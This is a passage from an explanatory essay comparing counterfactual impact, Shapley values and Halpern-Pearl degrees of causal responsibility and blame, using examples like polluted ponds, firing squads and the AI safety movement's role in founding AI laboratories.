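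His point about unspecified alternatives is harder to answer. Yudkowsky at first wanted superintelligence built quickly, so in a world without his warnings he might have taken up another subject, or he might have spent the next twenty years trying to hasten AGI and raising money for it. Frontier AI might have arrived later than it did in the first case and sooner in the second.

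## Shapley values: a share of the joint result

People who ask how much of the laboratories' founding was due to Yudkowsky, Thiel or Google want shares that add up to the whole. Counterfactual impacts may not do so. When each party behind Victoria's $1 million donation took full credit, their impacts added up to $3 million, while Newton's and Leibniz's impacts on the invention of calculus added up to zero. In 1953 the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule whose shares always add up to the joint result. The rule is part of cooperative game theory, the study of how groups can share what they gain or lose by acting together.

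### Averaging over every order

A *coalition* is any subset of the actors, considered as if only they had taken part, and v(S) is the value that coalition S would have produced by itself. Imagine that the actors join one at a time, and that each takes credit for whatever the total gains on their arrival. The credit then depends on who happens to come when, so Shapley averaged it over every possible order:

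*φ(i) = (1/n!) × the sum, over all n! orders, of [v(P with i) − v(P)]*

Here φ(i) is actor i's Shapley value, n is the number of actors, n! is the number of orders in which they can join (six for three actors, 24 for four), and P is whoever joined before i. Many orders put the same people ahead of i, so one can also add up by coalition. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, give this second form:

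*φ(i) = the sum, over every coalition S without i, of [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]*

The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i, where s is the number of actors in S.

Alice and Bob's joint project P does 15 units of good if both of them pay and none otherwise. Whoever joins first adds nothing, and the other then adds 15. Each adds an average of 7.5 across the two possible orders, which is half the counterfactual impact that each could claim.

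With three actors the shares can be unequal. *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) gives an example in which three firms carelessly pour chemicals into a salmon farmer's pond. The fish die once the pond holds 75 units. Firm 1 pours 50 units, and firms 2 and 3 pour 30 each. If the damage counts as 1, the firm that brings the pond to 75 units or more adds all of it.

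| Order of joining | Firm 1 adds | Firm 2 adds | Firm 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. On that test firm 1 is liable and the other two are not, since the fish would have died even if either one of them had not acted. Ferey and Dehez point out that the but-for test uses only one marginal contribution, the one an actor makes by joining all the others. The Shapley value also counts contributions to smaller coalitions, so a firm can have contributed to a harm without being necessary for it. If two careless campers each light a fire that would have burned down the same lodge on its own, neither is liable under the but-for test, but the Shapley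 value assigns half the harm to each.

For two actors the relation between the two measures is simple enough to work out once and for all. A joins first half the time and second half the time, so:

*φ(A) = ½ v(A) + ½ [v(A and B) − v(B)]*

The expression in brackets is A's counterfactual impact. Taking that impact away from both sides leaves the gap between the measures:

*φ(A) − impact of A = ½ [v(A) + v(B) − v(A and B)]*

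If the two actors are substitutes, meaning they achieve less together than the sum of what each would achieve alone, the gap is positive and the Shapley value exceeds counterfactual impact. If they are jointly necessary, the gap is negative. If neither affects what the other achieves, the two measures agree. The gap is the same for both actors because swapping A and B doesn't change it.

In one of the earlier bed-net cases, the Against Malaria Foundation's $1 million drew in $400,000 from the Gates Foundation. The two were complements, so the Against Malaria Foundation's Shapley value of $1.1 million is lower than its counterfactual impact of $1.2 million. In another, its $1 million displaced British government money. The two were substitutes, so its Shapley value of $875,000 is higher than its counterfactual impact of $750,000.

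For early AI risk advocacy, the Shapley value is less extreme than counterfactual impact in both directions. An introduction without which DeepMind would have had no money has an enormous counterfactual impact but a much smaller Shapley value, because the result also needed Hassabis, Legg and an investor. One more company spending on neural networks in 2014 has almost no counterfactual impact but still gets a share. A critic of the movement who switches from counterfactual impact to the Shapley value will therefore blame Yudkowsky less for what he did in 2010 and blame latecomers more.

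### Four axioms and what they buy

Averaging over orders may look arbitrary, and the usual defence is that no other rule meets four conditions.

*Efficiency* requires the shares to add up to the value that all the actors produced together. *Symmetry* requires two actors who would add the same amount to every coalition to receive the same share. The *null player* condition gives nothing to an actor who adds nothing to any coalition. In Ferey and Dehez's example, Smith drives too fast on a distant highway while others push a parked car off a mountain. He has done something wrong, but his share of the damage to the car is zero. *Additivity* requires an actor's share of two results combined to equal the sum of its shares of each. Someone who works out the movement's share of the harm from acceleration and its share of the safety gains separately, then subtracts one from the other, relies on additivity.

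According to Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value*, Shapley himself listed three conditions, one of which covers both efficiency and the null player rule.

The axioms leave only one possible answer. The simplest kind of joint result has a value of 1 if every member of some group is present and 0 otherwise. Anyone outside the group is a null player and gets nothing. The members are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal shares, and efficiency makes those shares add up to 1. In a group of three, for example, each member gets a third. Every other joint result is a sum of these simple ones, each multiplied by some number, so additivity determines its shares too.

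In the salmon pond example, the damage occurs if firms 1 and 2 are both present, or if firms 1 and 3 are. Adding those two simple results counts the damage twice when all three firms are present, so one subtracts the result that needs all three. Firm 1 gets ½ + ½ − ⅓, or two thirds. Firms 2 and 3 each get ½ − ⅓, or one sixth. These shares match the table, but this method doesn't require listing any orders.

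Kumar and colleagues, who study how people use Shapley values to explain the predictions of machine-learning models, think this argument proves less than its users suppose. Dropping any one condition allows other rules. For example, one rule gives null players nothing and divides the total equally among the rest, so each of the three polluters would pay a third. This rule satisfies efficiency, symmetry and the null player condition, so only additivity rules it out. Kumar and colleagues find additivity the hardest condition to justify, because the sum of two unrelated games has no obvious meaning. They quote a standard textbook by Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein, which calls the condition "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than the others.

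There are two good replies. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, proved that one need only apply the axioms to a single game and combinations of its own subgames, so nobody has to add up unrelated games. One can also replace additivity and the null player condition with the requirement that an actor's share depend only on its own marginal contributions. Together with efficiency and symmetry, this requirement leads to the same formula, and it is much easier to accept. The equal-split rule violates it, since a polluter's payment would change with the number of other firms that had any effect.

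Adding up the movement's harms and gains makes sense as long as they are separate, but they may not be. A year of acceleration probably does more damage in a world with few safety researchers than in one with many. If so, acceleration and safety have no separate values to add, and one has to put a value on whole outcomes and divide that value.

Kumar and colleagues have a second criticism that bears more directly on the founding of DeepMind. When a group produces nothing of value unless every member takes part, the Shapley value gives each member an equal share, however much they contributed. Their example is a model that multiplies its inputs together, where one input can be far larger than the others and still get no more of the credit. If DeepMind's first round needed Hassabis, Legg, the Summit's organisers and Thiel, each gets a quarter, so Hassabis's years of preparation count for as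 much as Thiel's cheque or the organisers' conference. This follows from the symmetry axiom, because the formula measures only how much each person adds to the value of a group, and the four are interchangeable in that respect. Those who think effort, money or risk should matter have to add them separately, for instance by giving the actors weights. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, match a weighted version to the way the American *Restatement of Torts* divides damages first by causation and then by responsibility.

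### Sempere's case for altruists

Most of the argument about using Shapley values to judge charitable work, and by extension movements, goes back to Nuño Sempere's 2019 post *Shapley values*. Sempere recommends that altruists choose projects by their Shapley value instead of their counterfactual impact.

In his leading example, Alice and Bob both prefer the joint project P when they maximize counterfactual impact, although the separate projects Q and R would together do more good. By Shapley value, P is worth 7.5 to each of them and a separate project is worth 10, so both choose the separate projects. In a larger version, each of twenty people can either be an indispensable member of a joint project worth 100 in total or do something worth 10 alone. Each person's counterfactual impact on the joint project is 100, so they all prefer it. Each person's Shapley value is 5, so by that measure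 they all work alone and produce 200 in total.

Shapley values also assign harm to people whose counterfactual impact is zero. Sempere puts the damage from the ten GPT-2 copyists at 10 million units. In any order, whoever comes first causes all of it and the other nine add nothing. Each person comes first in a tenth of the orders, so each is responsible for a tenth of the damage, or 1 million units. Under this method, people can't excuse a dangerous act by saying that somebody else would have done it, but their share of the damage shrinks as more people take part. If a hundred people had released the model, each would be responsible for only a hundredth of the same damage.

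Sempere also wanted to stop people from gaining credit through timing. Alice could wait until Bob has paid his $1,000 and then claim all 15 units. A charity that sends vaccination reminders could claim every extra vaccination because the government's clinics were already there, while a government that built clinics after the charity had set up could claim them all too. Sempere gives the example of an imaginary Indian state of 10 million people. The government spends $60 million and vaccinates 3 million of them, and a charity's reminders, which cost $100,000, add another 500,000. The reminders achieve nothing without clinics, so the 500,000 depend on both and each gets half. The charity ends up with 250,000 vaccinations at 40 cents each and the government with 3.25 million at about $18.46 each, so the charity's share is much smaller but also much cheaper per vaccination.

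Sempere's hiring example contains a small error. An organisation has a job in which somebody would do 100 units of good, and seven qualified people apply who would otherwise be idle. Sempere gives the organisation 85.71 and each applicant 2.38. But the organisation adds the full 100 in every order except those in which it comes first, which happens one time in eight with eight actors, so its Shapley value is 87.5. The seven applicants share the remaining 12.5, or about 1.79 each. His figures are right for six applicants. He guessed that with n applicants the organisation gets (n − 1)/n of the value, but the correct fraction is n/(n + 1), which also fits the figures he gives for two and three applicants. The error doesn't affect his point that the organisation with the scarce position gets most of the credit, while replaceable candidates get little but more than zero.

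Sempere acknowledges an awkward consequence. If saving a life takes a charity to hand out nets, GiveWell to research the charity, the philosopher Peter Singer to popularise it, and a donor with $5,000, the donor's counterfactual impact is one life. The donor's Shapley value is only a quarter of a life, so a life now seems to cost $20,000. He defends the higher price by assuming that each of the four spends $5,000 and that saving another life means repeating all four steps. Sometimes it does, but GiveWell doesn't have to repeat its research for the next donor, and Singer doesn't have to repeat his lectures, so another $5,000 saves another life.

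### When the others have already paid

The philosopher Toby Ord made the general version of this point in a comment on Sempere's post. Once Bob has irrevocably paid for his half of P, Alice does more good by completing it than by funding Q. But if she chooses by Shapley value, 7.5 for P and 10 for Q, she funds Q, and the world is 5 units worse off. Choosing by Shapley value leads to the same mistake in Parfit's rescue missions, because each rescuer's Shapley value on the platform is an equal share of the hundred lives.

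Under Ord's own hybrid remedy, Alice should treat Bob's payment as part of the background and apply the Shapley value only among people whose decisions are still open. If hers is the only open decision, she is the only actor, so her Shapley value equals her counterfactual impact of 15. Ord added that a choice can be settled before anyone has acted on it. If Bob hasn't paid yet but will certainly support P for family reasons, Alice should treat his money as already there.

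A defender of Shapley values can answer that Alice miscalculated. Had she been alone, she would have funded Q, so v(Alice) is 10, not zero. Bob's stranded $1,000 is worth nothing by itself. Her Shapley value is ½ × 10 + ½ × 15, or 12.5, if she completes P and 10 if she funds Q, so she now chooses correctly. This works because her choice changes only the final total, and her share includes a fixed fraction of that total, so whatever raises the total also raises her share. But then she could have compared the totals directly, as she would with the counterfactual measure.

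In the discussion under Manheim's post, the commenter Vasco Grilo argued that the Shapley value never misleads anyone who correctly identifies the live decisions. Another commenter, tobycrisford, replied that counterfactual impact never misleads anyone who correctly predicts what others will do, and Grilo agreed. Both methods go wrong when their users are mistaken about other people, and neither provides the knowledge they lack.

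Manheim replied to Ord that fewer decisions are settled than it seems. Funders who have already committed their money this year will notice what another funder does, and that funder will face them again next year. He pointed to the big international malaria funders, which adjust their spending to what effective altruists give. Also, if everyone treats early commitments as fixed, a donor who commits early to a pet project can pull in other people's money, as Bob would have done with Alice's $1,000.

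How far this applies to the movement's early history depends on the case. Thiel, Hassabis and the institute met only a few times before the first investment, and that investment looks like a single decision. In 2015, Musk and Altman were responding to DeepMind and knew that it would respond to them.

Shapley values can lead people to do too much even when every decision is still open. tobycrisford showed this with another version of the vaccine race, in which three teams could each try for a discovery worth 8. Trying costs each team 2 and succeeds half the time, independently of the other teams. If one team tries, the expected profit is 4 − 2 = 2. With two teams, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to three quarters, so the expected total profit is 6 − 4 = 2. With three, it is 7 − 6 = 1.

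The first team to join therefore adds 2, the second adds nothing, and the third takes away 1. Each team's Shapley value is the average of these, ⅓. If each team joins because ⅓ is better than the 0 it would get by staying out, all three join and together make 1, whereas one or two teams would have made 2. tobycrisford first put each team's Shapley value above 2, and Grilo corrected this to ⅓ using a general formula given in the same discussion. For N teams with chance p, prize V and cost c, each team's Shapley value is V × [1 − (1 − p)^N]/N − c.

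Grilo objected that a positive Shapley value only shows that acting beats doing nothing, whereas real teams have other uses for the money. He would have them compare Shapley value per unit of cost, which here is 7/6 before subtracting the cost. This helps if a team has a better use for the money, but if the alternative is to keep it, the third team still joins because 7/6 is more than 1.

The fix used in Alice's case works here too. If we value each coalition at the best it could do, the three teams together are worth 2, because one of them stays at home, and each team has a Shapley value of ⅔. But this gives the team at home the same share as the others, though it has done nothing except be available. That might be a fair way to divide a prize among three partners, but it is a strange way to describe who made the discovery.

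The game also counts against Sempere's boldest claim, that the total is best if everyone maximises their own Shapley value per dollar. He argued for this informally by treating each dollar as an actor and funding the projects with the highest values first. This procedure fails when a later dollar reduces the worth of earlier ones, as the third team's money does.

In a comment, Michael St. Jules asked Manheim what "maximise Shapley value" could mean. If it means maximising the sum of everybody's Shapley values, then by efficiency it means maximising the total, and nobody needs to compute individual shares. If it means maximising your own, it can reward you for getting in the way. He used an example from Manheim's post in which a bystander pushes the paramedics aside, revives the patient and damages the patient's spine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rescue is worth 1 and the injury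 takes away 0.4. The paramedics alone would have achieved 1, while the bystander, with or without them, achieves 0.6. The bystander's Shapley value is ½ × 0.6 + ½ × (0.6 − 1) = 0.1, which is positive even though the patient would have been better off if the bystander had stayed away.

Similarly, a new AI laboratory that does some safety research but provokes its rivals into rushing can have a positive share of the safety gains and still leave the world worse off than if it had never opened.

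Manheim conceded on 21 March 2023, the day after he published a post in which he called the Shapley value the indisputably correct approach to cooperation. He told St. Jules, "You're right that Shapley values are the wrong tool", and edited the post. But he didn't accept that the remedy was simply to model counterfactuals better, which he thought amounted to telling people to get the right answer. He now thought that the underlying problem was judging each act separately by its consequences, and that philosophers had long known this to fail for cooperation.

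Researchers who select training data for machine-learning systems have reached a similar conclusion from experiments. A common method gives each piece of data a Shapley value based on how much it improves a model's accuracy, then keeps the pieces with the highest values. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) shows that, without assumptions about how the data combine, this method can do no better than picking at random. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, explain that many different games have the same Shapley values, so the values can't reveal which subset would do best. A game with three actors, for example, has seven coalition values but only three Shapley values.

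Suppose a building job needs at least one carpenter and one plumber, and two of each turn up. All four have a Shapley value of a quarter, so a foreman who can hire only two and chooses by Shapley value might hire two plumbers. Tian and colleagues found that the usual method of selecting data by Shapley value tends to keep near-duplicates. They got better selections by scoring data separately for each test question and favouring data that help with questions not yet covered. A donor who funded AI safety groups according to their share of past successes would run the same risk, because the groups with the highest shares might all do the same thing.

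None of this affects the use of Shapley values to divide credit afterwards, which St. Jules thought was their purpose. Another commenter, jh, thought they work only where all the parties agree on what is valuable. That seriously restricts their use in Alice and Bob's choice of project, since partners with different aims have no shared total to maximize. But a historian dividing up the consequences of the AI laboratories needs only one measure of value, which can be the historian's own. Altman regards faster progress towards AGI as broadly good and Yudkowsky regards it as a disaster, but each can work out shares using his own measure without persuading the other.

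### Worlds that never existed

Even for that purpose, the method needs a lot of information. Ferey and Dehez note that only one of the figures it uses, the value of the full coalition, is a fact. The rest are estimates of what would have happened if some actors had taken part and the others had not. Calculating counterfactual impact also requires a hypothetical world, but only one for each actor assessed.

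The number of coalitions roughly doubles with each new actor, so n actors have 2ⁿ − 1. Finding the counterfactual impacts of ten contributors to the rise of AI means imagining ten alternative histories, while finding their Shapley values means imagining 1,022. For twenty contributors, the figures are 20 and 1,048,574. Some of these histories are easy to value, since DeepMind without Hassabis, Legg or anyone like them is worth nothing. But if the outcome is the arrival date of frontier AI, few are easy to value. Google and the chip makers might have built it without the movement, Thiel or Musk, and the value of that one coalition would then largely determine the Shapley values.

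When there are too many coalitions to evaluate, Sempere suggests approximating, for instance by drawing a few thousand joining orders at random. This saves work when a computer can test each coalition. For example, a researcher can measure what a training set is worth without certain items by removing them and retraining the model. But nobody can rerun 2010 without the Singularity Summit, so one has to guess what historical coalitions would have achieved. Sampling reduces the number of guesses but leaves each one as uncertain as before.

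The formula also averages over some orders that could not have happened. In half of them Google arrives before Hassabis, when he has not yet founded the company it would buy. Kumar and colleagues doubt that an average over every possible comparison is a sensible summary, because people who ask for an explanation usually have one comparison in mind. They use the philosopher Peter Lipton's example of a beetle whose wings grow long only at certain temperatures, and only if it carries at least one of two mutations. The beetle carries both. Someone who asks why its wings grew long wants to hear about the temperature, which was necessary, rather than the mutations, neither of which was necessary. The Shapley value gives the temperature two thirds and each mutation a sixth, the same split as in the salmon pond.

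Kumar and colleagues discuss a proposal to average only over orders that put causes before their effects. This gives up symmetry and changes the shares a great deal. When several actors were all needed, the last one is credited with the whole result, because the earlier contributions had no value until then. The advocates' introduction of 2010 would be credited only with what it could have achieved if nobody had followed it up, and Google would be credited with whatever needed both DeepMind and Google's money.

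## Degrees of causal responsibility and blame

When two neighbours both ring the fire brigade about the same fire, neither call has any counterfactual impact, while the Shapley value gives each caller half the credit. Computer scientists also measure such contributions by counting how many other things would have had to change before the outcome depended on a particular person. Here the count is one for each neighbour, because if the other had not rung, hers would have been the only call. The method grew out of attempts to define what it means for one event to cause another.

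### Causing what would have happened anyway

*Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) begins with a real case in which three police marksmen ended a five-hour siege in London by shooting a barrister who had aimed his gun at them. The post-mortem found wounds to the brain, heart and liver, each of which would have killed him. By the but-for test, no marksman caused the death, because the other two shots would have killed him anyway.

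A *structural causal model* represents such a case with variables and equations. Each variable is something that could have gone differently: whether the barrister aimed, whether the commanders gave the order to be ready, whether each marksman fired and whether the barrister died. Each equation determines the value of one variable from others. In this case, a marksman fires if the order has come and the barrister aims, and the barrister dies if at least one marksman fires. To find out what would have happened if the first marksman had held his fire, one replaces his equation with "does not fire", keeps the other equations and works out the result. The other two marksmen still fire, and the barrister still dies.

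Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl used these models to define causation. In their definition, an act causes an outcome if the outcome would have depended on it under some *contingency*, an imagined change to the other variables. If the second and third marksmen had not fired, the death would have depended on the first marksman's shot, so his shot is a cause. The same reasoning applies to the other two. The barrister's act of aiming is also a cause, and it needs no contingency because nobody would have fired without it.

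If every contingency were allowed, far too much would count as a cause. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, explain the restriction with two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it a moment before Billy's would have. To distinguish the two throws, the model needs variables for whether each rock hits, with Billy's hitting only if Suzy's has not. The definition then requires that, under the contingency, the act still bring about the outcome even when the events in between are held as they actually were. Billy's rock actually hit nothing, so if we imagine that Suzy had not thrown but hold that fact fixed, his throw doesn't break the bottle and is not a cause. An investor who was ready to back DeepMind but arrived after Thiel had paid would be in Billy's position.

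Halpern changed the definition in 2015. The earlier version lets a contingency give other variables values they never had, as when we imagined two marksmen holding their fire. The modified version lets a contingency hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. Under this version no single shot passes the test, and the cause of the barrister's death is all three shots together. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, works through the same result for two assassins whose bullets strike at the same instant, and notes that Halpern is willing to call each part of a joint cause a cause. The two versions therefore agree on simple overdetermined cases.

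The modified version gives odd results in other cases. In an example from Halpern and Pearl, a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots it, or if C loads and shoots his own. A loads the gun, B doesn't shoot, and C does. A plainly did not cause the death. Beckers adds that C would have held his fire if B had pulled the trigger. The modified version then counts A's loading as part of a cause, because the prisoner would have lived if A had not loaded the gun and B had pulled the trigger. Beckers rejects this, since B's gun never went off.

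Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, object to clearing Billy of responsibility. He is cleared because his rock did not hit, but that was nobody's decision. They argue that if Suzy and Billy were assassins who fired at the same moment without knowing of each other, we would hold both responsible whichever bullet arrived first. Beckers would say that the assassin whose bullet arrived second did not cause the death but is still to blame for shooting. That description seems better because it separates what someone caused from how badly they behaved.

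### One over k plus one

Chockler and Halpern turned the yes-or-no definition into a number. An actor's *degree of responsibility* for an outcome is

*1/(k + 1)*

where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on the actor. Anyone who is not a cause has a degree of zero.

Their main example is an election with eleven voters. If Mr B beats Mr G by 11–0, each voter's choice would have decided the result only if five others had switched, making the vote 6–5. So k is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If Mr B wins 6–5, k is 0, and each of his six voters has a degree of 1. The five who voted for Mr G have a degree of zero. In the siege, each marksman has a degree of 1/3 and the barrister has a degree of 1.

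The formula is close to Parfit's idea of the smallest group that could have prevented a harm. When people act independently, as in the election, an actor's degree of responsibility is one divided by the size of the smallest group that includes the actor, could have prevented the outcome and has no unnecessary members. Parfit used such groups to decide who had acted wrongly, while the formula uses their size to measure how responsible each member is.

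Unlike Shapley values, these degrees do not have to add up to 1. The table compares the measures for several votes, for the ten people who each released GPT-2, and for the three firms that polluted the salmon pond. In the votes, a missing supporter counts as a vote for the other side.

| Case | Counterfactual impact | Shapley value | Degree of responsibility | Sum of degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
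| Each winning voter, 11–0 | 0 | 1/11 | 1/6 | 11/6 |
| Each winning voter, 7–4 | 0 | 1/7 | 1/2 | 3½ |
| Each winning voter, 6–5 | 1 | 1/6 | 1 | 6 |
| Each of ten GPT-2 copyists | 0 | 1/10 | 1/10 | 1 |
| Firm 1 (50 units) | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 2 for all three firms |
| Firms 2 and 3 (30 units each) | 0 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 2 for all three firms |

In such cases the sum never falls below 1, because the degrees of responsibility of the members of the smallest group that could have prevented the outcome already add up to 1. These degrees are not shares of a fixed total, so a sum of 6 does not involve the triple counting that troubles charities. Courts likewise do not shorten a murderer's sentence because a second person took part in the murder. Lagnado and colleagues cite the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who holds that several people can each be fully responsible for what a group does, in the sense that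 nothing diminishes their responsibility.

Because only the smallest group counts, the measure ignores how many groups an actor belongs to. Baier and colleagues show this with a three-player game. Player 1 chooses one of two modes. In mode A, players 2 and 3 secretly choose heads or tails. In mode B, player 3 sees the result of a coin toss before choosing heads or tails. The outcome is bad if the two sides don't match. No player can rule out a mismatch alone. Players 1 and 3 can rule it out together if player 1 chooses mode B and player 3 copies the coin. Players 2 and 3 can also rule it out by agreeing on heads in mode A and having player 3 copy the coin in mode B. Players 1 and 2 can't, because player 3 might choose the wrong side.

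Each player belongs to a group of two that could have prevented the mismatch, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. But player 3 is needed in both groups, so the Shapley value gives player 3 two thirds and the others one sixth each. Baier and colleagues add that degrees of responsibility can be compared between situations, such as a landslide and a close election, whereas the Shapley value ranks actors within a single situation.

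A degree of responsibility also depends on how the outcome is described, and it doesn't measure the size of the effect. If a friend's phone call delays your dinner by an hour, until nine, the friend's degree is 0 for the fact that you ate and 1 for the fact that you ate at nine. Neither number reflects the length of the delay. Or suppose, with invented dates, that frontier AI arrived before 2030 because of someone's work. That person's degree for "AI before 2030" is 1 whether it would otherwise have come in January 2030 or in 2050. Subtracting a movement's degree of responsibility for acceleration from its degree for safety gains therefore gives no meaningful result. The sizes of the two effects have to come from another source.

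Chockler and Halpern acknowledge several of these limits. The only voter in a 1–0 election has a degree of 1, and so does each winning voter in a 100–99 election, though a voter in the larger election could reasonably say that many others voted the same way. They suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. The degree also depends on how the model divides up the actors. If it treats the other ten voters in the 11–0 election as a single variable, one change to that variable makes the remaining voter critical, and that voter's degree rises from 1/6 to 1/2. Similarly, someone's degree of responsibility for the race between laboratories could change a great deal depending on whether Google counts as one actor or as thousands of employees.

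Chockler and Halpern propose weighting the variables to handle unequal contributions, but their example contains a mistake. One person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch that can bear 999, another dumps 100, and the porch collapses. Chockler and Halpern give each person a degree of responsibility of 1/2. By their own rule it should be 1, because the porch would have survived if either had stayed away, and weighting makes no difference since nothing else needs to change. The weights do matter if either load alone would have broken the porch. The unweighted degrees are then 1/2 each, and the weighted ones are 0.9 for the person who dumped 900 pounds and 0.1 for the other.

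### What the actor expected

The degree of responsibility takes the facts as known. To assess a decision, Chockler and Halpern define a *degree of blame*, which is the degree of responsibility the actor should have expected. It is the average degree of responsibility across the situations the actor considered possible before acting, weighted by probability.

In their example, ten marksmen form a firing squad. One rifle has live bullets and the rest have blanks, but nobody knows which rifle has the live bullets. All ten fire and the prisoner dies. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have zero. Each has a degree of blame of 1/10, because each thought there was a one in ten chance that he had the live bullets. If the marksman with the live bullets had been certain that his rifle held blanks, his degree of blame would be zero, even though he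 killed the prisoner.

This last case shows why it matters whose beliefs go into the calculation. Suppose a doctor gives a patient a drug that is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. If the doctor did not know of the danger, her degree of blame calculated from her own beliefs is zero. A lawyer would argue that the danger was in the medical literature and that she should have checked the patient's blood pressure, which would make her degree of blame high. The calculation can also use her beliefs after the death. According to Chockler and Halpern, legal theories have used all three standards.

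They apply the third standard to a farmer, Joe, whose insecticide raises his neighbours' chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. His neighbour Glenn catches one, which costs him $300 in discomfort and lost work. Out of every thirty people who catch a cold near a sprayed field, twenty would have caught it anyway, so the probability that the spraying made the difference is one third. That is Joe's degree of blame, so his share of the cost is $100. Before anyone fell ill, the spraying's expected cost to Glenn was only $30.

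Anyone who relies on what OpenAI did in 2022 to blame Yudkowsky for an introduction he made in 2010 is using the third standard. Whether he or anyone else in the movement could have foreseen the race is part of judging their conduct, which Chockler and Halpern do not claim to do. Their definitions leave out intentions and alternatives, so they can be used to show that Truman was partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but not whether he acted wrongly.

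Beckers tries to specify which expectations make someone responsible for an outcome, and starts from two existing proposals. Halpern and the psychologist Max Kleiman-Weiner hold people responsible for an outcome if they could have made it less likely. The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees hold people responsible if they could have made it less likely that their own act would cause the outcome. The two proposals usually give the same verdict, but Beckers describes a case in which they differ.

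A bomb has two switches. If only the first is on, two detonators fire, one of which works only because the second switch is off. If only the second is on, a third detonator fires. If both are on, the first switch alone causes the explosion. An assassin who controls the second switch thinks there is a 60% chance that his colleague will turn on the first. If he leaves his own switch off, there is a 60% chance of an explosion, and leaving it off would be one of the causes. If he turns it on, an explosion is certain, but there is only a 40% chance that he will have caused it. He turns it on, his colleague does nothing, and the bomb explodes. By Braham and van Hees's condition he is not responsible, because he chose the option less likely to make him a cause. This is clearly wrong, since he raised the chance of an explosion from 60% to 100%.

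The other proposal fails for a firing squad whose members are all sure that the rest will shoot. None of them thinks he can make the death less likely, so the proposal implies that none is responsible. Beckers therefore ranks the conditions. On this account, people are responsible for an outcome they cause if they thought another choice would have made it less likely, or would have left it equally likely but made them less likely to be a cause of it.

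This rule applies to Altman's 2015 email, in which he said that AI was almost certainly coming whatever anyone did. If the outcome is that somebody builds AGI, Altman believed that starting a laboratory did not make it more likely, but starting one did make him more likely to be one of its causes, so by Beckers's rule he would share responsibility. If the outcome is that dangerous people build AGI first, Altman believed that OpenAI made this less likely, and the rule excuses him as long as that belief was sincere.

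Beckers's rule also has a graded version, in which people are more responsible the more difference they expected their act to make. Suppose one assassin is known to be reliable and the other almost never shoots, and this time both do. The reliable one is more responsible, because he expected his shot to determine whether the victim died, while the other expected the victim to die anyway. Lara Kirfel and David Lagnado found the same pattern when they asked people to judge cases of this type. When both acts were necessary for the outcome, participants instead held the person who acted out of character more responsible, as Beckers's measure also predicts.

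### Blame for a group, divided among its members

Basing blame on what each person expected can excuse too many people. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, imagine a hundred fishermen on a lake whose fish will die out if ten or more of them overfish. Each is fairly sure that at least ten others will overfish, so he does too, and the fish die out. None of them thought he could save the fish by himself, and they were right, so each one's individual blame is close to zero even though together they destroyed the fishery.

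The two authors first work out the blame for the group and then divide it. Group blame depends on how much the members could have lowered the chance of the outcome by coordinating and on what coordination would have cost:

*group blame = drop in probability × (N − extra cost) / N*

Here N is a number larger than any of the costs, and it determines how much cost excuses inaction. The calculation uses the alternative plan that gives the highest result. If the fishermen have no common language, the cost of coordinating is very high and the group's blame is near zero. If they could easily have agreed on a system of fines, the group's blame is high. For the AI laboratories, the meeting at SpaceX in which Hassabis explained DeepMind's plans to Musk and Hoffman is evidence that talking was easy but trust was hard to establish.

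Friedenberg and Halpern then divide the group's blame by Shapley value. In their example, a bill needs four votes from a committee of seven. All seven want it to pass, but some would please their constituents by voting against it, and five vote no. Member 1 thought each of the others had a 60% chance of voting yes. She also thought that any group of members could apply pressure, at a cost of 100 per member, and raise everyone's chance of voting yes by 5 percentage points for each member in the group. She expected changing her own vote to cost her another 2,000. Given these beliefs, the whole committee's blame is about 0.39 and hers is about 0.07.

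The variations are more informative than the figures themselves. If changing her vote costs her 500 instead of 2,000, her blame rises to 0.12 and the committee's stays the same. If she thinks pressure is less effective, at 3 points per member, the committee's blame falls to about 0.32 while hers rises slightly, because her own vote matters more when persuasion is weak. A member with the same beliefs who voted yes still has a blame of about 0.02, since she too could have pressured the others.

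Some philosophers think such a division is impossible in principle. Friedenberg and Halpern mention David Cooper, who compared collective responsibility to the flavour of a stew. The flavour comes from how the ingredients combine, so no ingredient accounts for a particular share of it. On this view, one can blame the committee even though no particular share of the blame belongs to member 1.

In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) compared several rules for dividing blame among AI agents that fall short of the best they could have achieved together. To reward good behaviour, they want a rule to satisfy *performance monotonicity* besides the familiar axioms. This means that if everyone else's behaviour stays the same, an agent who does better should not get more blame. They proved that no rule can combine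 this property with efficiency, symmetry and zero blame for agents who never make a difference.

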